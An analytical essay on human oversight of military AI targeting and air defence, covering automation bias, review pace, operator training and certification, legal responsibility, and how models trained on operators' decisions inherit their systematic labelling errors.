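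More detailed information removed the gap between officers and software. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract, which reports that such explanations also made people consider recommendations more thoughtfully. If so, the interface can change trust without more training. An important further test is whether explanations raise approval of good recommendations more than of bad ones.

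An Australian experiment also found that soldiers trust machines less automatically than many researchers assume. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that people making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations did not always give weight to information from a decision-support system. None of these studies randomly assigned soldiers to different training, so the best evidence that training works still comes from engineering students working with a simulated spacecraft.

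### When targets arrive faster than anyone can check them

The West Point participants had at most ten seconds to judge each aircraft, but there were only ten aircraft. Critics of military AI object that in war the machine may keep producing targets faster than people can check them, leaving operators no real choice, however talented or well trained they are. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has long argued that a person must be able to deliberate about a target, and that allowing only a few seconds to veto an attack invites automation bias. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgment becomes a procedure when recommendations come too fast for people to question.

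Shereshevsky gives an example in which human analysts find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI finds 50 in a day. One person reviewing all 50 in an eight-hour shift has less than ten minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, that person can check 16, and the remaining 34 either go ahead unexamined or wait.

Whether attacks wait until an operator has examined them depends on the operator's role. An operator in the loop must approve each attack, so they can in principle let the queue grow, and they lose that choice only if commanders insist on keeping up with the software. When the operator is on the loop, attacks go ahead unless the operator stops them, so the objection about speed is strongest for autonomous weapons. Who sets the pace also matters. An army choosing buildings to bomb can slow down, but a battery facing twenty incoming missiles has to respond before they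 hit.

Hawley blamed poor training for Patriot crews approving whatever the computer recommended, but a well-trained crew could do the same under enough time pressure.

The 2026 war with Iran shows how fast targeting has become, but not how long people spend on each decision. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report, write that the American Maven system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Before the war, twenty people in an army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war.

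Software can speed up the targeting process without shortening the commander's review. Suppose analysts used to spend six hours gathering information and a commander ten minutes deciding. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the process is about 25 times faster and the commander still has ten minutes. But if the same commander now receives ten times as many targets, the time for each must fall unless others share the work. Published accounts of the war do not give the number of reviewers or how long they spent, so we can't tell whether American operators had a real choice.

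The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is partly about how long operators spent checking each target. Early press reports on the war in Gaza said that the software listed suspected fighters and that operators had only seconds to approve each one. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think this was probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Sharma writes in the *Journal of Defence Studies* that the Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, but that a definite account of how it works is hard to find. But The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes David Kovar, an AI specialist with American defence contracts, who says that people were not really checking whether the targets were legitimate.

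Training could do little in either version. If operators had only seconds, they couldn't check. If commanders had set a low standard of evidence, an operator could check carefully and still approve a weak case because it met that standard. Training could also do little about the number of civilian casualties considered acceptable. The NZ Herald reports that the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, quoting soldiers, says this number rose to about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The military replies that its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. If the soldiers are right, an operator trained to spot the machine's errors would have found none in such a strike, because the accepted number allowed those casualties.

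### Giving operators time and a reason to use it

The most direct answer is to limit the pace. If a force has five reviewers working eight-hour shifts and wants twenty minutes for each target, it can approve at most 120 targets a day, and the software should queue no more than that. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany propose legal limits that would have a similar effect. The law could presume AI-assisted strikes unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allow them only against high-value targets. They want to stop armies from attacking everything the law permits merely because they now can, but fewer permitted strikes would also leave more time to review each one. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

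An air defence battery can't control how many missiles are fired at it, but its commander can narrow the classes of target and the zone for automatic fire so that the operator only has to watch the doubtful cases. The commander makes that decision before the attack, when things are calmer. This works as long as the software can recognise doubtful cases, and it could not do so with the British Tornado.

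Better interfaces could help operators use their time better. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a product from the software company Palantir that flags possible civilians near a target and asks a person to confirm or reject each finding. This could catch people whom a tired analyst overlooks. But it also gives the operator another machine output to judge, and Palantir's engineers are not an independent source on how well it works. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the best designs make users verify advice for themselves, while oversimplified or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

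Checking properly does not always take much longer. In the experiment with 88 students, those who had seen an early failure examined more of the evidence but did not take measurably longer to decide. This is somewhat encouraging for training, although the students did not have a thirty-second deadline and the difference in checking was small.

Organisations also need rules that protect an operator who slows things down. By October 2024, nearly sixty countries had endorsed an American-led declaration that calls for states to train personnel to reduce automation bias, and *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) recommends practical guidance along with training. Kahn and colleagues point out that orders can undermine both, and that if procedures direct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the procedures are at fault. A useful rule would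 let an operator delay action on a target without penalty and require a commander who overrules the delay to record why.

A force could find the fastest pace a crew can handle by planting wrong recommendations in an exercise and speeding it up until the crew stops catching them. This limit will vary between crews and probably fall towards the end of a long shift, so the pace in real operations should stay well below it.

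## How long training takes and when an operator counts as qualified

How fast a crew can check targets depends partly on how long its members have trained and how recently they have practised. Four durations matter: the length of the initial course, the time operators then need on the job to become proficient, the time they stay in the post before the force moves them elsewhere, and the interval at which their skills need renewing.

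In an invented example, a course lasts 5 months, new operators need another 12 months to become proficient, and both periods count towards the posting. An operator is then proficient for 19 months of a 36-month posting, but for only 7 months of a 24-month one. To have ten proficient operators at any time, the force needs about 19 people in the post with the longer posting and about 34 with the shorter one.

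Cutting the course by two months would give each person two more months of proficient work, provided the shorter course taught as much, while extending the posting by a year would add twelve. A force short of skilled supervisors may therefore gain more by extending postings than by redesigning the course.

### Patriot crews and air traffic controllers

In their 2006 report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley and colleagues compared the preparation of American Patriot crews with that of Israeli crews, who operated the same weapon, and American en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports. The controllers do similar work to Patriot crews but for the opposite purpose. The table adds up the stages the report describes.

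| Job | Courses | Time on the job | Total | What the person may then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | about 4 months | 4 months or more | about 8 months | Direct a battery's engagements |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | 19 weeks | 4 months or more | about 9 months | Assist that officer at the screens |
| Israeli Patriot enlisted operator | 6 months | 4 to 12 months | 10 to 18 months | Assist the officer and lead a squad |
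| Israeli Patriot officer | 15 months | 16 months or more | 31 months or more | Join a three-officer crew during alerts |
| US en route controller | 4 months | 24 to 36 months | 28 to 40 months | Direct traffic without supervision at one centre |

The American Patriot figures are estimates from people who knew the training, and all the figures are twenty years old. In 2017, Hawley still thought the US Army had not substantially lengthened its courses.

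The laboratory concluded that both of the other organisations prepared people for more than three times as long as the US Army did, which is true of the controllers and Israeli officers but not of Israeli enlisted operators. The fastest Israeli enlisted operators took only slightly longer than the fastest American ones, and the slowest took twice as long as the slowest Americans. Much of the difference between Israeli and American officers arises because Israel chose its officer candidates from its best sergeants, who had already worked at the screens. The Israeli officers' 31 months also include a three-month basic course for officers.

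All Israeli operator training was about the air battle, whereas more than half of the American enlisted course was about maintenance, leaving less than ten weeks for learning to fight. Israeli crews did their on-the-job training in simulators. The controllers' academy gave each trainee two instructors, one to coach and one to check particular skills.

How much an operator learns on the job depends on how much practice the job provides. An air traffic controller handles real aircraft on every shift, but a Patriot crew may go through a whole posting without seeing an enemy missile. Operators therefore probably learn much less in four months with a Patriot battery than controllers do in four months at a control centre, unless they practise with simulated engagements during quiet periods.

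The order of training may matter too. The Federal Aviation Administration, which employs the controllers, noticed that trainees who had spent time observing at a centre before their formal course learned faster and failed less often. A missile unit could easily copy this. But this wasn't a controlled comparison, and trainees who had already seen the job may have been more certain that they wanted it.

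The comparison can't show that longer training produces better supervisors, because the laboratory had no error rates for the Israeli and American crews. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that Israel or the aviation authority has found the right length. They want the Army to determine it by experiment rather than by administrative convenience.

### How many hours make an expert

Research into expertise also supports longer training. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist whom Hawley and colleagues cite, divides learning into three phases. People first collect facts, then turn them into skills through long supervised practice, and finally reorganise what they know by reflecting on it and comparing it with related fields. A course can cover the facts and much of the practice, but reorganising knowledge takes private study or later professional education.

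Norman says it takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness say it takes 10,000 hours to go from novice to expert. They count only deliberate practice, in which people work on their weaknesses with a coach who tells them what went wrong.

These figures are too demanding to use as a condition for qualifying. Doing 5,000 hours in two years means 48 hours a week without a holiday, and operators also stand guard, maintain equipment and do paperwork. Someone who managed ten hours of coached practice a week would need nearly ten years, far longer than the 36-month posting in the example. The figures also draw heavily on fields such as music and chess, where the rules are stable and a mistake is soon obvious. Later research has found that practice explains much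 less of the difference in performance between people in professional work than in music or chess. Even so, the figures make it likely that a Patriot officer who qualifies after eight months is still a beginner.

It is better to define proficiency by what an operator can do. Hawley and colleagues criticise Army courses in which everyone moves at the same pace and finishes on the same day. They argue that people learn at different speeds, so trainees should leave when they reach a set standard. This makes planning harder, since nobody knows when a trainee will be ready. A unit that is short of people will also be tempted to lower the standard, so someone outside the unit should set it.

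### Keeping people in the job

An operator who needs a year or more to become proficient is most valuable towards the end of a posting, when the force is about to move them. A separate career field can solve this by letting people change units without changing jobs. In 2024, the US Navy created the robotics warfare specialist career field for enlisted sailors.

Other American services may follow. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gave the project until 4 December to direct the services on robotics career fields and ratings, the Navy's term for enlisted occupations. The memo doesn't give the length of training or postings in these fields.

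The command is due to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027, just under ten months after the deadline for the career fields. A recruit who started training on the day of that deadline could complete a nine-month qualification like the American Patriot operator's, but not a longer one like the Israeli officer's or the air traffic controller's. At first the command will therefore have to rely on people who already have experience with drones or air defence, or accept beginners.

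### How skills fade

People lose skills they don't use. Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined earlier studies of skill loss in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998) and found that after more than a year without practice, people performed on average 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. They lost more skill at mental tasks and tasks that demanded accuracy than at physical tasks and tasks that demanded speed. Deciding whether a machine has misclassified an aircraft is a mental task that demands accuracy, so operators probably lose this skill quickly without practice.

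Working a shift every week may not keep a supervisor's skills from fading, because a normal shift mainly gives practice in accepting correct classifications. Hawley and colleagues cite the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who warned that normal work in an automated setting does not always maintain the skills people need in extreme situations.

More accurate software makes the problem worse because operators see fewer real errors. An operator who sees 20 machine errors a year when the software is 99.5 per cent accurate would see about two at 99.95 per cent, and would therefore need more simulated errors to stay in practice.

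Israeli Patriot operators had to pass periodic practical exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed automatically lost their place on alert duty. The automatic penalty matters because a commander short of crew would otherwise have a strong reason to overlook a failed exam.

A force should set the interval between exams by measuring how fast its own operators' skills decline. Suppose newly qualified crews catch 85 per cent of planted errors and lose five percentage points for each month without practice. If the lowest acceptable rate is 70 per cent, they need a refresher after three months. A crew that practises catching planted errors every week might go much longer without one.

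### Whether autonomy shortens training

One attraction of autonomy is that operators may need less skill and therefore less training. AI-guided drones in Ukraine support this for one part of the job, because last-mile guidance spares operators from steering by hand during the last seconds.

Suppose a six-week drone course spends three weeks teaching trainees to fly the final approach by hand. If software flew the approach instead, instructors could drop most of those three weeks. They would still have to teach trainees to reach the area, find a target and tell an enemy vehicle from a friendly one, because operators still do all of this. The tenfold increase in successful AI-guided strikes that Ukraine's defence ministry reported doesn't measure how much training time the software saves, because Ukraine could have achieved the same increase by buying many more of these drones without shortening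 training.

Hawley and colleagues hold instead that automation changes what operators must learn and often makes the preparation more demanding. They draw on the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that "smart" technology can make people worse at making decisions. It filters out information that experienced operators use. It also keeps beginners from seeing the raw data, so they never learn which signs go together. A trainee who has only seen the software's symbol for a missile, for example, may not know how a descending jet's height and speed would look. The technology also gets people used to waiting for it, which makes them reluctant to search for themselves.

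Both views can be right, because they concern different tasks. An operator steers a drone into a target on every flight and sees the result at once. Autonomy can shorten training by taking over tasks like this. Operators rarely have to recognise a misclassified target, and they may never learn whether they decided correctly. Autonomy adds to training by creating this task, which also requires them to understand both the situation and the software.

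Even the operator of a cheap drone needs some of the training that a missile crew needs. If the guidance software loses track of a tank, the force loses a drone and the operator can launch another. But if the software switches from the tank to an ambulance beside it, the operator has a second or two to notice, provided that the radio link still works.

Neither the Ukrainian ministry nor the Army laboratory compared training times for a group trained with autonomy and a group trained without it. For now, it is sensible to assume that autonomy frees some time in the course and that operators need this time to practise handling rare failures. A force short of recruits may shorten the course instead. It would notice the time saved immediately, but might not discover that operators lacked this practice until one failed to stop a wrong attack.

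### What American policy requires

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets American policy on autonomous weapons, requires the armed services to establish training and review it periodically. According to *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, the training must ensure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to defeat the weapon.

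Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive also requires people who authorise the use of such a weapon, direct its use or operate it to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. They probably could not take appropriate care unless someone had explained the weapon's weaknesses to them.

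People other than the operator at the screen also need this training. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. Someone must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. For a drone without a radio link, all the human judgment comes before launch, so the planners and the commander need the training most.

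Another clause requires that the people who work with the technology be able to explain it. Deveraux doubts that this is realistic for modern machine learning. If the developers can't explain why a model classified a truck as a missile launcher, no course can teach an operator to explain it. Operators could at least learn the situations in which the model has failed in tests.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update of the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the requirements described above are those of the 2023 version.

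In a letter to the defence secretary, the American senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could increase the risks to American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update sped up the introduction of weapons, shortened their testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Less testing would also harm training, because instructors depend on tests to know where the software fails.

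The Pentagon's responsible AI division, which should help to spread such knowledge, is short of staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, found that in February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI strategy were incomplete. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026) that the shortage could make it harder to teach the armed forces about AI. The division does not train weapon crews itself, so the shortage is a sign of the subject's priority rather than the quality of crews' training.

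### What international agreements and British policy require

The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023 calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to use it. It also asks for training against automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

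Britain's 2022 policy, the source of the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", requires people to understand the AI systems they operate as well as their role demands. For some roles, this includes knowing when not to use the system. The policy lets the armed forces decide what each role demands.

A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Deveraux traces how training came up in these talks. In 2018 some delegations argued that operators must know the weapon's characteristics, be sure that these suit the surroundings, and have enough reliable information to decide consciously and lawfully. In 2021 the American delegation said that the relevant authorities should certify personnel, which goes further than the clauses above from its own directive. In its 2023 report, the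 group said that states should train operators and limit a weapon's targets, running time and area.

By November 2026 the experts had agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states at that month's Geneva review conference left the question open and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia were among the states that opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Any new duty to train operators is therefore unlikely to take effect before 2028, and it may not be a legal duty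 even then.

The American, British and international texts broadly agree on what an operator should understand. None sets a minimum length for training, a pass mark or an interval for renewal, so an army could satisfy the wording with either a one-day briefing or a two-year apprenticeship.

### A certificate for operators

Deveraux proposes a formal qualification to fill part of this gap. The Pentagon, or each service, would put one organisation in charge of doctrine and training for autonomous weapons. For the Army, he suggests the centre that trains artillery and air defence troops or the one that trains aviators. That organisation would oversee an additional skill identifier, a code in a soldier's personnel record that shows a qualification beyond their main job. The Army already has such a code for autonomous systems engineers, but the new one would cover using the weapons in combat.

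Deveraux models the course on the Army's training for joint fires observers, who help direct artillery and air strikes. Candidates would pass academic requirements and then carry out simulated missions under an examiner, who would test their knowledge and ability to adapt. He does not say how long the course should last. He argues that experience with other munitions is not enough, since even dropping a bomb differs from firing rockets or mortars.

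Under his proposal, an attack meets the requirement for appropriate human judgment if it is lawful and a trained and certified staff planned it. The staff would use a checklist to set the flight path, the area, the permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. This would give commanders a clear rule in place of a directive that uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. But a weak exam would weaken every decision that relies on the certificate. A staff that had only memorised the checklist would formally satisfy the policy, much as the Patriot crews of 2003 had completed their training.

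The exam therefore needs enough difficult cases to separate good operators from lucky ones. Suppose one operator catches 85 per cent of wrong recommendations and another catches 60 per cent. If the exam contains five wrong recommendations and the pass mark is four, the stronger operator passes about 83 per cent of the time and the weaker one about a third of the time. With twenty wrong recommendations and a pass mark of sixteen, the stronger operator's chance is almost unchanged, but the weaker one's falls to about 5 per cent. The longer exam also needs plenty of correct recommendations, so that candidates can't pass by rejecting everything.

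A single certificate for all autonomous weapons would be too broad. Someone who can plan a strike by a drone that has no radio link has not shown that they can supervise an air defence battery. Airline pilots hold a general licence and a separate rating for each type of aircraft, and weapon operators could do the same.

Deveraux's certificate also may not cover missile defence crews, because he treats defence against incoming missiles as teamwork between people and machines, not as the use of autonomous weapons. The best-documented training failures come from these crews, so a force that adopts his plan should include them explicitly.

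### Requalifying after a software update

A software update can immediately make an operator's knowledge out of date. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors in 2,000 cases, eight of them involving descending aircraft. The crew has learned to check every descending aircraft, so it catches those eight and misses the other two. After an update, the classifier makes only five errors, but four of them involve small drones that the crew doesn't think to check. The crew now misses four errors, twice as many as before, even though the classifier makes half as many.

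Directive 3000.09 addresses software changes mainly through requirements for the weapon. Its 2023 version requires new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates. It also requires the military services to review training periodically, but the training clause doesn't require operators to requalify when the software changes.

The rule for air traffic controllers is stricter. A controller who moves to another centre repeats the on-the-job training, although experienced people may finish faster. The aviation authority treats knowledge of the local airspace as part of the qualification. Knowledge of how the current software fails is equally part of a weapon supervisor's qualification.

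How much retraining operators need after an update should depend on the size of the change, because repeating the whole course every time would take too many of them off duty. A new menu needs only a short briefing. A retrained classifier needs a new set of planted errors, chosen from the cases that the new version gets wrong in tests, and an exam before the crew goes back on alert. A new firing mode needs proper instruction and practice as a team, because in Hawley's account the F-18 case depended on what one order would do in one mode.

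This works only if the developers list each version's known errors and send the list to the instructors before the update reaches the battery. It would fail for a system that keeps learning in use, because operators would have no fixed version to qualify on. Armed forces could avoid the problem by freezing the model between scheduled updates.

### Poor training and criminal responsibility

Poor training will often make a conviction less likely when an operator mistakenly lets a weapon kill civilians. Under the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. An operator who honestly believes that the symbol on the screen is a missile does not intend to attack an airliner. The treaty also limits whom the court can try, because the United States, Russia and Israel are not members.

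Some courts have gone further. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that recklessness can be enough. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. Training therefore counts against an operator who was taught that the software mistakes descending jets for missiles and who approves an apparent missile as a target without checking, because that operator has knowingly taken a risk, which an operator whose instructors never mentioned the fault has not.

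National military law can also punish carelessness. In the American armed forces, negligently failing to perform a duty is an offence called dereliction of duty. The official manual excludes people who fail because they lack the ability, such as a recruit who tries hard in rifle training and still can't qualify. A weapon operator who did their best after a poor course could also argue that they lacked the ability.

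A certificate would weaken that defence, since a prosecutor could present it as proof that the operator knew the duty and could carry it out. This is fair if the exam tested the skill the operator lacked. If the exam tested only drills, the certificate could shift blame from the people who designed the course to the person who passed it. The record of an operator's qualification should therefore list the situations the operator has practised, as well as the date of the pass.

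Convicting the commander instead is difficult. Under the Rome Statute, commanders can be responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. This rule does not apply if the operator made an honest mistake and committed no crime. A commander might still be guilty of dereliction for putting an unqualified crew on duty, and the state may owe compensation if it broke the law of war, but possibly nobody would be criminally responsible for the deaths.

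Deveraux argues that people, particularly military commanders, are responsible for unintended attacks. He cites a principle that United Nations experts adopted in 2019, that accountability can't be transferred to machines. He recommends fixed procedures for reporting and investigating such attacks, and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. Instructors could then build exercises from real errors. Operators will report their own errors less readily if prosecutors can use the reports, which is why American military aviation keeps safety investigations separate from those that can lead to punishment.

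## How a model trained on operators' decisions copies their errors

Armed forces store much of what operators see and do, and developers can use these records to train the software for the next weapon. That software can then repeat an operator's mistakes after the operator has left the post. Whether it does depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern it can detect.

### From the console to the model

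Suppose a drone films a farmer's pickup truck on a farm road. The operator, or an analyst who watches the footage later, draws a box round the truck and selects "military vehicle" from a menu. Nobody discovers the mistake, and the image and its label go into a dataset. In testing, a model trained on that dataset calls a similar truck military. The testing program counts the answer as correct because it compares the answer with the label on file, not with the ground truth, meaning what the truck really was.

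Labels on images are only one kind of record that a model can learn from:

| Record | What the model learns | What the record often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label on an image | To recognise objects | What the object really was |
| Control action, such as a turn or a dive | To steer, search or aim | Why the operator did it |
| Approval or rejection of a recommendation | To predict what an operator would accept | Whether the operator checked before deciding |

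Approvals can be the weakest evidence of human judgment. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect people to start simply selecting the software's top option once they have found it is usually right. An approval given this way only repeats the software's answer. The record is even harder to interpret when the operator is on the loop, meaning the weapon attacks unless they intervene, because it looks the same whether they agreed with the attack or weren't watching.

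### What the training rewards

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce the actions that humans took in recorded situations. Each record pairs a situation *s*, such as a radar track, with the action *a* that the operator took. For every situation the model assigns a probability to each possible action. The training program adjusts the model to make the following sum as large as possible:

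log p(a₁ | s₁) + log p(a₂ | s₂) + … + log p(aₙ | sₙ)

Here p(a₁ | s₁) is the probability the model gives to the operator's action in the first situation. The sum grows as the model gives higher probabilities to the recorded actions. Training on labelled images usually uses the same formula, with the label in place of the action.

The formula does not depend on whether the operator was right. Suppose ten crews see the same track, a friendly jet that their screens show as a missile. Eight crews fire and two hold fire. If the model gives firing a probability of p, its score for these ten records is 8 log p + 2 log(1 − p). The score is highest when p is 0.8, where it is −5.0 using natural logarithms. A model that gave firing a probability of 0.05 would be much closer to the correct decision, but it would score −24.1, and further training would push it towards 0.8.

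The finished system may do worse than the crews. If it always takes the most probable action, it will fire at this track every time, whereas the crews held fire in two cases out of ten.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a dataset contains 100 military vehicles and 900 civilian ones. Operators label all the military vehicles correctly but label 90 of the civilian ones as military.

If the 90 errors are random, perhaps because operators sometimes pressed the wrong key, about one in ten civilian vehicles of every kind has the wrong label. No feature of the images distinguishes the mislabelled vans and buses from the others, and nine out of ten have the right label, so the model's best answer for all of them is "civilian". A good model can therefore be right on all 1,000 vehicles and still score only 91 per cent against the operators' labels, because it disagrees with the 90 wrong ones.

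Now suppose the operators made all 90 errors by labeling every civilian pickup truck in the dataset as military. This is a systematic error, meaning it recurs in the same kind of case. The model learns that pickup trucks are military and agrees with every label.

| | Random errors | Every civilian pickup truck mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the operators' labels | 91% | 100% |
| Vehicles correctly classified | 100% | 91% |
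| Civilian vehicles classified as military | 0 | 90 |

A developer who has only the operators' labels would choose the worse model. Even that model's true accuracy of 91 per cent is misleading, because 90 of the 190 vehicles it classifies as military, and would offer as targets, are civilian.

Asking several people to label the same images won't necessarily reveal the problem. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff’s Alpha* (2019) describes experiments on how far annotators agree, how professionals compare with crowds of online workers, and how faulty labels affect an object-detection model. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict. Two annotators who independently made the random errors above would have an alpha of about 0.47, but if both called every pickup truck military, their alpha would be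 1. High agreement may therefore show only that the annotators learned the same wrong rule, though low agreement is still a useful warning.

Majority voting also fails to correct errors that annotators share. If three annotators each mislabel a random tenth of the 900 civilian vehicles, a majority vote would reduce the errors from 90 to about 25. But if all three believe that pickup trucks are military, the trucks will still be mislabeled. How operators are selected and trained therefore affects the data as well as their own performance. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to engage early and trust the system. A model trained on decisions from a hundred such crews would have learned the same habit more firmly than a model trained on decisions from one.

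Whether an error is random also depends on whether it correlates with anything in the model's input. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes labelling as tedious work that can lead to burnout and errors from fatigue. These errors will look random if tired annotators label a mixture of images. But if one team always finishes its shift with footage filmed at dawn, the errors will cluster in images with long shadows, and the model may learn to misclassify vehicles in that light.

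A correct decision can look arbitrary to anyone who trains a model on it if the log omits the information the operator relied on. For example, an operator may refuse a shot because the flight plan lists an airliner, while the log contains only the radar track.

Random errors can also do harm. A small dataset may not contain enough correct labels to outweigh them, and a large model can memorise individual errors. In the example, a model that reproduced the labels' frequencies would also give every civilian vehicle a 10 per cent probability of being military. If a commander allowed the weapon to attack anything with a probability above 5 per cent, it could attack all the civilian vehicles.

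### When the copy is better than the original

Psychologist Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) is a well-known parallel to the random case. Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had decided from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a simple formula that predicted that person's judgments from the scores. On average, the clinicians' judgments correlated at 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated at 0.31. The formulas did better because each gave the scores the same weights every time, while the clinicians sometimes judged similar patients differently.

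Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, compared this result with similar ones in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979). The copy beat the human judges in each case. But Dawes also tried formulas with random weights, choosing only whether each score should count for or against a diagnosis. These did almost as well as the copy on Goldberg's data (0.30), and a formula that weighted all the scores equally did better (0.34). The copies' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from consistency, not from any special insight they took from the clinicians.

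A model trained on an operator's decisions could therefore be more reliable than the operator, particularly at the end of a long shift, which is a good reason to use such data. In Goldberg's case, however, removing the clinicians' inconsistency raised the correlation by only 0.03. Fitting a formula to the actual diagnoses raised it by another 0.15, to 0.46.

A formula also copies any mistake the clinician makes consistently, such as relying too heavily on one score, just as the vehicle model copies the error about pickup trucks. Goldberg's clinicians and formulas used the same test scores, but a weapon operator may have heard something on the radio that the model will never receive.

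### Decisions without a known outcome

Goldberg could tell who was right because he had a diagnosis for every patient. Military records are often less complete. Suppose software recommends 200 targets on the ground, and operators approve 120 and reject 80. Footage of the strikes shows that 100 of the approved targets were military and 8 were civilian, but the other 12 remain unclear. Nobody investigates the 80 rejected targets.

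The operators' accuracy could then be anywhere from 50 per cent, if all the rejected targets were military and all the unclear ones civilian, to 96 per cent, if the reverse was true. Researchers who study bail decisions call this the selective labels problem, because a court finds out whether a defendant commits another crime while on bail only if the judge grants bail.

A developer has no good way to fill the gap from the records alone. Training only on the 108 verified cases leaves out the kind of target that operators refused, so the model has no examples of the cases where caution mattered most. If the developer instead labels every rejected object as civilian, the model learns the operators' wrong rejections as correct. The verified cases may also contain errors, because a burnt-out pickup truck can look much the same whether it belonged to an army or a farmer.

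This problem is smaller in air defence. If a crew spares an aircraft near its own airfield, the aircraft will usually land or attack, and either outcome shows what it was. A truck that a drone operator spares may drive out of view.

### How small errors build up

Unlike a wrong label, which affects one object, a wrong control action changes the situation the model faces next. Skilled operators correct small deviations early, so their recorded flights contain few large ones. A model that drifts off course therefore reaches situations for which it has almost no training examples, where it is more likely to make another error that can take it further off course.

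Researchers ran into this problem in the late 1980s, when a van at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer from a human driver. The driver stayed in the middle of the road, so he gave no examples of how to get back there. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon, showed that in the worst case the harm from a copy's errors grows with the square of the number of decisions.

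Suppose a drone makes ten decisions a second during a 30-second approach, or 300 in all, and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong on flights like those in its training data. If errors didn't affect later decisions, an average flight would contain 0.3 wrong decisions. But if the first error took the drone into unfamiliar surroundings, where all its later decisions were wrong too, about 26 per cent of flights would go wrong, and the average would rise to about 41 wrong decisions per flight. If the approach took a minute instead, the average would be about 149.

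A test on recorded flights would miss this, because it compares the model's choices with the operator's only at points along the operator's route. The drone above would score 99.9 per cent. The example is extreme, since many real drones can recover from a small deviation, but it suggests that software which guides a drone for the last few seconds has less time to build up errors than software which searches for targets for an hour.

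### Project Maven's labels

Most of what is publicly known about military training data concerns image labels. The American target-recognition programme Project Maven began in 2017 with labels from people who had never operated a weapon. According to The Intercept (2019), Google, then a contractor on the project, sent satellite images to the company CrowdFlower in October 2017. CrowdFlower passed the work to online gig workers, through the kind of website that can pay as little as a dollar an hour. They marked buildings, trees and other objects without knowing they were working for Google or the military.

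Such workers probably make different errors than a drone crew does. They have no habit of expecting an enemy, but they may not know what a missile launcher looks like. Their instructions matter a great deal, because a wrong rule would lead every worker to make the same systematic errors. Google's engineers improved their instructions during the first month.

Lawfare reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended in 2019, and that the Maven team kept using them afterward, with another company maintaining them. Errors the models learned from the early labels could therefore have remained in use after the people who commissioned those labels had left.

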